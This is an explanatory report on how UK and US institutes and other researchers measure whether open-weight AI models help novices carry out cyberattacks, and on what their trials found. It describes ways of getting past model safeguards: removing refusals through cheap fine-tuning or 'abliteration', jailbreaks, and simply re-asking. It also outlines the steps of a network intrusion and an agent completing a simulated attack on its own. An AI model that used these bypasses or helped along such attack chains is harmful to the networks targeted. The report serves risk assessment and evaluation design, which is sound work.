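# Government-Funded Tests of Whether Open-Weight AI Models Make Cybercrime Easier

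## Open-weight models, the skills cybercrime needs, and the institutes that test them

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed-weight model stays on servers that its developer runs or approves, and people use it through a website or a programming interface (API). Models of both kinds can now write software, find security flaws in it and operate a computer over many steps, which makes them useful both for defending networks and for breaking into them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, both government bodies, test how much these models could help an attacker.

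Open-weight models matter most here because nobody can recall the weights once others have copied them. There is also less evidence about human users for these models than for closed ones. In the main government-commissioned trial with human participants, the research organisation RAND used closed models, so any claim about what a novice could do with an open one rests partly on inference.

### What publishing the weights changes

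A model's weights are billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that encode what the model has learned. Publishing them does not make a model fully open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers often release the weights but keep the training data and code private. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can adapt it to almost any purpose, which is what matters for misuse. Licences do little to prevent prohibited uses. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

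The developer of a closed model controls access to it, so it can monitor what people ask for, run classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for signs of misuse), ban accounts, fix a weakness when someone finds one, or withdraw the model. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these system-level safeguards, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a test report from mid-2026.

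The remaining safeguards are those trained into the weights, chiefly a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can remove that tendency with further training. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites researchers who did this to a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping the model's abilities intact. Another technique, abliteration, finds the internal signal that accompanies refusals and deletes it. Often an attacker would not need either technique. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused requests from AISI's testers, who got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

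Refusals offer some protection against misuse by beginners. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, another Chinese open-weight one, refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). But it refused none of the tasks that involved building working attack code when no malicious purpose was stated. One competent person can also remove the refusals and upload the modified model, which a beginner then only has to find.

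Not everyone can run the largest models on their own hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre graphics processors, which few people have at home. A criminal can rent such machines or use a company that hosts the model, and that company may keep logs and close accounts. Some oversight can therefore continue after a model is published, but it is divided among firms that a customer can choose between, and it does not cover anyone who runs the model on private hardware. That privacy also appeals to legitimate users such as hospitals and banks, which can run an open model without sending their data to anyone.

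### A simple intrusion, step by step

Suppose a criminal wants to extort money from an accountancy firm with forty computers. The first step, finding a target, takes more patience than skill, because free software has been able to scan the internet for exposed machines for decades and public search engines list many of them.

Attackers usually get into a firm's systems with a stolen password, an email that tricks an employee into giving one up, or a known flaw in a machine that the firm has not updated. Before AI, a beginner could buy access from initial access brokers, criminals who break into companies and sell the way in. Toolkits such as Metasploit, made for security testers, also package ready-made attack code for known flaws, and NTIA noted in 2024 that Metasploit was already free online. Finding a flaw that nobody else knows about is far harder and still takes an expert or one of the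 most capable models.

The criminal now controls an account belonging to, say, the receptionist. It cannot open the partners' files or touch the backups, so the next step is to gain administrator privileges by finding an outdated program or a careless setting. Free scripts will list possible weaknesses, but working out which of them applies on this machine, and what to do when the obvious one fails, requires an understanding of the operating system.

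The intruder then moves through the network, collecting more passwords, working out which servers hold the client records and the backups, and trying to reach them without setting off an alarm. Tools exist for this too, but every network is different, and a downloaded tool is little help to someone who cannot interpret its output. Most novices would probably fail here or when trying to gain administrator rights.

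The last step, stealing or encrypting the data, is easy by comparison. Anyone with administrator access can simply copy the files, and criminals could rent encryption software well before chatbots existed. Groups that offer "ransomware as a service" supply the program and the payment site in return for a share of the ransom, although the established ones vet the people they work with.

Security specialists call such a sequence an attack chain because each step depends on the one before. A novice with a 90% chance of success at each of four steps and a 10% chance at a fifth, gaining privileges, would have a 6.6% chance of completing all five (0.9⁴ × 0.1). A model that raised the chance of gaining privileges to 50% would raise the overall chance to 33%, while one that made an easier step certain would raise it only to 7.3%. These figures are invented and treat each step's odds as fixed, but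 they illustrate why a long list of tasks a model can help with may reveal little about whether more people can now finish an attack.

Help with an easy step can still do damage by increasing the number of attacks. In 2024, NTIA thought open weights might help attackers most in the near term with phishing, meaning deceptive messages that extract passwords. Criminals could already do this, so doing it faster mostly means more attempts by the same people, and NTIA worried that the volume might overwhelm the police.

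AISI sorts cyber tasks by the experience a human would need to do them. The lowest level is "technical non-expert", followed by apprentice (roughly one to three years in cybersecurity), practitioner (three to ten) and expert (more than ten). A technical non-expert is still comfortable with computers, and AISI gives a data analyst as an example. Much of the public worry about AI and crime concerns people with less technical knowledge than that.

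### Uplift, marginal risk and three different questions

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI than a similar person can without it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines it more loosely, as help beyond what the user already knows. The stricter definition is better because it requires a comparison group, which can have access to a search engine.

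AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an example from biology. Non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate this implies for the AI group depends on the internet group's rate. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be 54%. If 2% had, it would be about 9%.

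Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already make possible. The baseline includes Metasploit, access brokers, every closed model that a criminal can trick, and every open model that people have already downloaded. A model can therefore give a novice a great deal of uplift while its release adds almost no marginal risk, if an equally good model came out the month before.

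People debating open-weight releases tend to conflate three questions: whether a model can do a task, whether a novice can do it with the model's help, and whether publishing the weights adds to what criminals already have. The evidence on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows that the answers can differ widely.

UK AISI and CAISI directly tested what Kimi K3 can do alone. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for tripping alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a way to complete the attack.

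No novice took part in that test. Specialists set up the software that lets the model act, placed it inside the network and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. A beginner would have to arrange all of that and notice when the model was repeating itself without making progress, so a beginner using Kimi K3 might do worse than the score suggests. But a beginner might also do better, because the model got to step 17 on average, and a person might supply whatever it lacked at that point, from a hint to a purchased password. Only an experiment with people can show which effect is larger.

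Whether Kimi K3's release adds anything depends on which models were already available. GLM-5.2, which anyone had been able to download since June 2026, reached step 11 on average in the same simulation, so the relevant measure is the gap between the two models. The baseline should also include closed models, because four that were already publicly available had completed the simulation, and a criminal who can get round their safeguards does not need open weights. AISI has found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it has tested, which suggests that open releases add less than they seem to. But some safeguards are getting harder to break. For some kinds of malicious request, AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as another released six months earlier. As closed models get harder to abuse, an open model of equal ability adds more.

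In 2024, NTIA concluded that the marginal cyber risk of open weights was unclear and probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's skill. It suggested that AI might merely continue a long trend of attack tools becoming easier to get, and that many hackers would not bother to change methods that worked. The point about tools still holds, but open models have changed a great deal. None available in 2024 could have carried out a network attack from start to finish.

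### Who runs the tests, and with whose money

AISI is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, including cyberattacks and fraud. AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which did not give the period the money covers.

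AISI has more than £15 million in its budget for grants to outside researchers. The UK government set up a £5 million Challenge Fund under AISI, which offers outside researchers up to £200,000 per project.

CAISI is much smaller. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the US Department of Commerce. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $11 million and the request for fiscal year 2027 at $28 million, which would partly fund cybersecurity testing and the analysis of Chinese models. CAISI too works with outsiders, including the company Scale AI, which developed a 600-question chemistry test with it under a partnership that began in February 2025.

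Its position has become unsettled. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out under the old name. That month the White House was planning to bring in three of the center's senior officials, who would report to the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Cairncross has since lost that job.

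The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that in November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics told the news agency that political control could lead to altered or muted findings. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The halt in publishing already hurts anyone who relies on public evidence, because much of what outsiders know about the cyber abilities of Chinese open-weight models comes from this small office and its British counterpart.

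Both institutes need developers' cooperation to test closed models before release. AISI has pre-release access to leading systems. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it accessed the American models through cloud services with system-level safeguards turned off.

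Open models require no such permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced some of the developer's published scores to rule out mistakes in the setup. CAISI (2026) took the same precaution with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, it left every model's trained refusals in place, so a criminal using a copy with the refusals removed might get somewhat more out of the model than CAISI did.

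The drawback of waiting until the weights can be downloaded is that the results arrive when nobody can reverse the release. The two institutes tested Kimi K3 earlier, between its launch on 16 July 2026 and the planned publication of its weights by 27 July. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only some of their cyber tests, and its overall cyber score came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

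## How to design an experiment that measures uplift from an open-weight model

Unlike tests of the model alone, a human uplift trial can show what a beginner would achieve with a model such as Kimi K3. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give everyone the same tasks and compare the results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, in which 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half with help from closed models such as GPT-5. Researchers could test an open-weight model in the same way, but they would have to decide which copy to hand out, who should install it and what to compare it with.

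### Who takes part

A trial of novices needs both a minimum and a maximum skill level. Someone who has never typed a command into a computer may fail with or without AI, and a professional may succeed either way, so testing either reveals little about uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study that set both limits for non-experts planning attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For the biological tasks, participants needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology but could not have a life sciences degree.

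The word "novice" can cover people with very different backgrounds. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people for eight weeks of laboratory work that modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques, yet half came from biological subjects. Designers of a cyber trial must similarly decide whether to count computer science students who have never carried out an attack as novices. RAND sorted its participants into skill tiers, which gives separate results for novices and technical people but bases each result on fewer participants.

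Participants' skill with AI matters too. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials. One, who worked at an AI company, expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups. Such training makes particular sense for an open-weight model, because people will have years to learn to use it.

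Criminals do not volunteer for experiments, so an uplift experiment has to recruit other people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, drew its participants from the staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who are presumably not representative of bioterrorists. Paid volunteers may also give up on a problem that someone expecting a ransom would keep at for weeks. It is hard to tell which way this biases the result. The trial overstates uplift if a determined person without AI might eventually find the answer on a forum, but understates it if a determined person with AI might keep questioning the model until it helped. A bonus for finishing reduces the difference in motivation but does not eliminate it.

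Random assignment keeps participants' own choices from distorting the result. If participants could choose whether to use AI, the confident ones might all choose it, and their confidence would then look like an effect of the model. In describing a trial of AI at work, AISI explains that researchers can attribute later differences to the AI if they draw two comparable groups from the same population and give AI to only one. Chance can still put most of the skilled people in one group, especially in a small trial, so researchers often sort participants by skill first and randomise within each level.

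Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and those without one may try less hard. Nobody has found a convincing placebo for a conversation with an AI model. But the people who mark the work can do so without knowing who had help. Hong and colleagues mixed samples from both groups before assessing them.

### What the control group may use

The control group can usually search the web but not use AI. This rule is hard to enforce now that search engines put AI-written answers above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' laptops and on the network, but 4 of the 76 people in their control group still reported occasionally using them. Leaving those four out did not change the conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, also mentions the risk that participants will consult a chatbot after hours. If AI helps at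 all, its use by the control group raises that group's score and makes uplift look smaller than it is.

Comparing people who use the model with people who have only web search measures all the help the model gives. To measure marginal risk, the control group needs web search and the best existing models, both open and closed. The closed models should keep their safeguards on, since a criminal would have to get around them.

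A trial with three groups can measure both the total uplift from AI and the new model's contribution to it. Suppose 20% of novices complete an attack with web search, 35% with web search and existing models, and 38% with all of these plus the new open-weight model. Total uplift is then 18 percentage points, of which the new model contributes three. A developer could truthfully report either number, but they would leave very different impressions.

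*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) applied the marginal approach to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, by comparing it with open and closed models that were already available. The weakness of this approach is that the baseline rises with each release. If every release adds three points to the one before, each looks harmless, but ten of them add 30 points. One researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Including a group with only web search in every trial would show the total increase.

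Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial closest to this design, though it concerned biology. The company gave ten people its new open-weight model, Beam, and ten others Kimi K3. They had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Because everyone had an AI model, the company could hide which one each person was using, which removes much of the difference in expectations between the groups. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points.

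Reflection AI acknowledged the small sample and concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no control group working without AI. At best it could rank the two models, and twenty people are too few even for that. For cyberattacks, the company ran only automated tests.

### Tasks, time limits and outcomes

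A trial of uplift should use tasks that some participants will complete and others won't, preferably at the steps where novices usually get stuck. If everyone in both groups succeeds, or no one does, the results can't show whether the model helped. Cyber trials often use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which participants prove they have broken into a deliberately vulnerable system by retrieving a hidden string of text. RAND built three attack chains from such challenges, covering networks, operating systems and the discovery of software flaws.

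A CTF challenge always has a solution, and usually nobody is defending the system. A researcher working on a cyber trial told Paskov and colleagues that if the environment is unrealistic, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" That overstates the problem a little, since a novice who cannot break into an undefended machine is unlikely to break into a defended one. But the result applies only to the attack methods that the trial includes. A model that gives no help with gaining administrator rights might still help a great deal with phishing.

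The time limit matters because participants who don't finish in time count as failures. Under a short limit, a model that only saves people time can seem to give them new abilities. A short limit can also hide uplift if participants need most of the session to learn to use the model. RAND allowed eight hours for its harder challenges, and Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions.

The main outcome should be whether each person completes the intrusion, because a half-finished one seldom benefits the attacker. Researchers should also record how many steps each person reached, since completion alone doesn't show how far the others got. They should choose the main outcome before the experiment starts, or they may be tempted to pick whichever gave the best result.

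Completion times can mislead when they leave out people who failed. RAND found that novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant and the comparison left out everyone who failed. Suppose that eight people finish without AI, in three hours on average. With AI, eight equally able people finish in two hours, and seven weaker ones, who would otherwise have failed, finish in six. The average among finishers rises from 3 hours to about 3.9, even though AI has slowed nobody down. With other numbers, the same error could make AI look more helpful than it is. An experiment can avoid this error by keeping everyone in the analysis and comparing the share of each group that has finished by each hour.

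### Calculating uplift and its uncertainty

Uplift in completion is p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the share of the AI group that succeeds and p₀ is the share of the control group that succeeds. The groups have n₁ and n₀ people, respectively.

uplift = p₁ − p₀

standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

95% interval = uplift ± 1.96 × standard error

The standard error measures how much the result would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial with new people. If they repeated it many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true uplift.

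In an invented trial with 40 people in each group, 20% succeed without AI and 38% succeed with it, an uplift of 18 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.38 × 0.62/40 + 0.20 × 0.80/40), or about 0.099, so the 95% confidence interval is 18 points plus or minus about 19.5, or −1.5 to 37.5. Because this interval includes zero, the result is "not statistically significant".

A headline might report that AI made no difference. In fact the success rate nearly doubled, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a gain of more than 37 points. The trial was simply too small to tell these apart. Its power, meaning the chance of a significant result if the true uplift is 18 points, was only about 44%. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, and the number of people that this requires in each group is roughly:

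n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀) ] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For 20% and 38%, the formula gives about 96 people per group. Because the formula squares the difference, small effects take far more people to detect. Detecting the three-point difference between the new model and existing ones in the earlier example (38% against 35%) would take about 4,000 people per group. No uplift trial that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had more than about 5,000 participants in total, and the median was 110. Trials with people can therefore detect a large jump in marginal risk, but they will usually miss the small increases from one open model to the next.

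Before the trial starts, a developer who wants to show that a model is safe should name the largest uplift it would tolerate. The trial should then show that the whole confidence interval for the uplift lies below that limit. Failing to find an effect is not enough, because a trial with only five people would probably find none even if the model provided real uplift. With a limit of five percentage points and a true success rate of 20% in both groups, the trial would need about 1,000 people per group for an 80% chance of showing this. Gupta and colleagues also argue for fixing the criteria in advance and require an effect to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

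Testing the same people twice can reduce the number of participants needed. In the Amazon study, one group planned an attack without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. Two other groups worked for only one day, one with the model and one without. Comparing the groups' first-day plans measures how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch. The second day is meant to measure how much it helps them improve a plan, but no group revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day.

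### Which copy of the model, and in what form

Participants could receive the model as its developer released it or as criminals would modify it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues for judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do with further training, because such a group can publish its version for ordinary users to download. The framework comes from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, so at least one company that publishes weights accepts the stricter test.

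The released version is still worth testing, since many beginners will use whatever they find first. Refusals can slow people down, and half of the participants with AI in RAND's trial encountered them. Giving one group the released model and another a copy with its refusals removed would measure how much protection the refusals provide. The existing open models in the control group need the same modification. Otherwise, part of what looks like marginal risk will come from removing the refusals.

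Open weights make it easier to give every participant exactly the same model, because researchers can run it on their own servers. A company can change a closed model during a trial without telling anyone. A researcher on a cyber study told Paskov and colleagues that the model planned for the study had begun refusing more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available.

The researchers must then decide whether to install the model for participants. Tse and colleagues note that running the largest open models takes expertise as well as computing power. If the researchers install the model and provide a chat window, they measure what it offers to someone who already has it working. Suppose participants in the invented trial had to set it up themselves, only 60% of the novices could do so, and the rest did no better than the control group. Uplift would fall from 18 points to 10.8.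 A sensible trial would instead offer participants a budget and let them choose between renting machines and paying for a hosted copy.

Whether the model is used as a chatbot or an agent may matter more than any of this. A chatbot gives advice that a person has to carry out, while an agent is a model that can use tools, such as a command line, and take many steps without a person directing each one. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) repeated RAND's challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, with models available in April 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants with 2025 chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours.

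The models had improved in the meantime, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the agent from that of a better model. The RAND researchers also operated the agent themselves and stepped in when a process hung. A new trial could address both problems by giving novices the same open-weight model, some as a chatbot and some as an agent. It would need to log what each person and each agent did because, as *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) points out, a captured flag alone does not show whether the model or the person solved the challenge. That distinction matters to defenders who want to know which missing skills still hold criminals back.

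### What the biology trial teaches

By 2025, leading models were beating experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues designed their laboratory trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks. Five people in the control group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed them.

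*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, explains that one or two lucky participants can change the result when numbers are this small. The formula above gives an uplift of about −1.4 percentage points, plus or minus 7.5, although it is only approximate with so few successes. This rules out the gain of more than 20 points that the researchers had planned for, but not a doubling of a small chance of success, because the 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The intermediate steps were more informative, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked.

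One explanation for the gap between tests and results is that laboratory work takes practice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts that many also failed because they used the wrong materials or method. One task required participants to choose DNA fragments at a computer and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 finished the task, so the hands-on work appeared to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested wrong fragments along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

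The models often gave bad advice, and they answered badly written questions poorly. Test questions written by specialists would not reveal that second weakness. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial's result may already be out of date.

Results differ when the task needs no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices attempted biology problems at a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. But the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Cyberattacks are more like these tasks than like growing cells, so a lack of manual skill should matter little. Asking poor questions or trusting wrong answers could still hold novices back, at least when they use a chatbot. An agent can run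 a command, read the error message and try something else without the novice having to understand what went wrong.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year, with quicker tests for each release in between, and tightening a model's safeguards if a trial later finds a problem. METR adds that this approach would not work for releases that nobody can reverse. For an open-weight model, the trial would have to finish before the weights are public, or the developer would have to rely on results from an earlier model and guess how much the new one adds.

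## What trials with human participants have found

Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, AISI worked with Trail of Bits, a security company, on its first study of how much easier language models made it for a novice to carry out a cyberattack. The company's specialists divided an attack into tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting data out of a network, and compared models' performance on each task with that of experts, without testing any novices. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, concluded that models might make a novice faster or more capable at a limited number of tasks.

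The institute openly acknowledged that those scores came from the specialists' judgement and that nobody had measured what novices could do without a model. Its early research on misuse found that web search and language models often gave people much the same information. Models were more useful than search when they could coach someone through a problem, but they were wrong so often that they might also leave a novice worse off. In February 2024 the institute said it wanted to run "human uplift evaluations", comparing AI with existing tools such as internet search. The cyber trial it commissioned from RAND began 19 months later.

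### Meta's study with an open-weight model

Meanwhile, Meta had tested people directly with an open-weight model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) describes an experiment with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and the other half had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice machine without AI, then an hour attacking a different one of similar difficulty with chat access to Llama 3 405B, the largest model in the family Meta was releasing. The four phases of an attack were scanning the network, identifying a vulnerability, exploiting it and gaining higher privileges.

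The non-experts completed 22% more phases with the model and the experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. The non-experts also took about nine minutes less per phase with the model, but it sped them up only in phases that would not have taken them much longer without it. No non-expert completed a whole attack in either one-hour session.

The design has an obvious flaw because everyone worked without AI first. Whatever participants learned in the first hour could have helped them in the second, which would make the model look more helpful than it was. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and mention two problems that worked against the model. Some participants rushed the second stage because they had meetings, and some did not like to interrupt the model while it wrote a long answer. There is no way to tell how far these effects cancelled out. Having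 half the participants start with the AI stage would have removed most of the difficulty.

Meta also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the paper alongside the model's release. The finding is still believable, because the model could offer little help. When Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 models attack a Windows server without human help, every attempt to exploit the machine failed across 85 test runs. Two years later, Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a simulated network attack alone, so a study of Llama 3 is very weak evidence of what people could do with a current open model.

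### RAND's trial for AISI

The RAND trial fixed the main flaw in Meta's design by randomly assigning different people to work with or without AI. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. The half with AI used only closed models, which were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial used three attack chains, each a series of questions leading to a complete attack. It was designed to study people below expert level, about whom there was little evidence.

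Aguirre and colleagues found that AI generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people in any skill tier completed a chain. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI.

Because almost everyone failed, it is very unlikely that a 2025 chatbot enabled a large share of participants to finish the harder attacks. About 78 people had AI. If none of them had completed a particular chain, the true success rate for people like them would very probably be below about 4% (a rule of thumb for zero successes divides three by the number of people). A few people did succeed, so the limit is somewhat higher. A trial of this size could easily have missed a rise from one person in a thousand to one in a hundred, which might mean many more successful attacks among a large population of would-be criminals.

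Differences in completion showed up clearly only on the easiest chain, because too few people completed the others. On that chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. RAND describes this as limited evidence that novices gain more, and suggests that it may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies of workplace AI use in which the weakest performers improve the most.

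RAND's summary gives the 18 points without a confidence interval or the number of novices, but the size of the trial limits how precise the estimate can be. If half the participants were novices, there were about 39 in each group. That is almost the size of the invented trial described earlier, in which an 18-point difference had an interval from just below zero to more than 37 points. The true gain may therefore have been negligible, or large enough to worry network defenders.

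The comparison between novices and technical people is even less certain, because it subtracts one uncertain estimate from another. If the tiers were equal in size and had middling success rates, the 13-point gap between them would have a margin of error of around 30 points either way. The gap could also arise without any skill-levelling. If 90% of the technical participants could already complete the easiest chain without help, AI could not have added more than 10 points to their score.

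#### Help with getting started

Novices gained most from the AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and attribute it to some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue.

Non-experts in Meta's trial showed a similar pattern, with the model speeding up phases that were already quick. In the biology laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people with AI were also ahead at most of the intermediate steps but no more likely to finish. Across the three trials, which used different tasks and models, chatbots helped beginners get further into a hard procedure, but few reached the end.

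Help with an easy step adds little to one person's chance of completing an attack chain, but many people give up at the first step. Suppose that 1,000 people consider trying an attack, 100 get past the first hour, and 2% of those eventually succeed. If AI triples the number who keep going and does nothing else, there will be six successful attacks instead of two. RAND's participants had signed up for the exercise, so the trial could not measure how many more people would begin. RAND's advice to companies does mention that AI may make attackers more persistent.

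The trial also does not show how much of the early gain came from morale rather than skill, since people who learned that they would have no AI may have become discouraged at the first obstacle.

#### Speed

Technical participants who completed a challenge did so 1.4 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 2.2 times as fast for novices. Neither difference was statistically significant, and so few participants finished that chance could account for much of either result. Both figures also leave out everyone who failed, so they may understate how much AI helped if it enabled some slower participants to finish the easiest chain.

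### Evidence from hacking competitions

Hacking competitions involve far more people than any trial, and some now admit teams that use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports on NeuroGrid, a 72-hour, 36-challenge event that compared 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Overall, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high. According to Hack The Box, the training company that ran the event, the rate was only 1.69 times as high among the top 5% of teams, and the best human team solved all 36 challenges while the best AI team solved 32.

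This looks like the skill-levelling that RAND tentatively described, and on a much larger scale. But teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, and connecting an agent to a competition platform takes some technical ability, so the AI teams may well have been stronger or keener from the start. A later competition run by the same company suggests that this is a serious problem. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in that event had used agents, and that most of the teams that might have needed help had not. Comparing its teams with and without AI would therefore partly measure how strong they already were.

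The narrowing advantage at the top of NeuroGrid is hard to interpret for other reasons. The top 5% of AI teams is only six teams, compared with 48 human teams. The ranking is also based on results in the event, whereas a measure of skill taken beforehand would be better. The number of challenges also limits the possible advantage, because an AI team can solve at most 1.8 times as many as a human team that solves 20 of the 36.

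One NeuroGrid result fits the point about finishing times. Among teams that solved challenges, those with AI were slightly slower on average, yet the best AI teams were three to four times as fast as the best human teams. AI could produce both results if it sped up strong teams and also helped weaker teams solve challenges they would otherwise have abandoned. The competition cannot confirm this explanation, but it gives some reason to distrust any single figure for how much AI speeds up an attack.

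There is much less evidence on beginners who use agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent framework to try to meet the standard set by a national cybersecurity contest. A case like this can show where a beginner gets confused or relies too heavily on the tool, but it cannot be used to estimate uplift because there is nobody to compare the student with.

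### The same challenges with agents

In RAND's retest of April 2026, Claude Code, running on the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge in under an hour each, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that non-experts could not in 2025.

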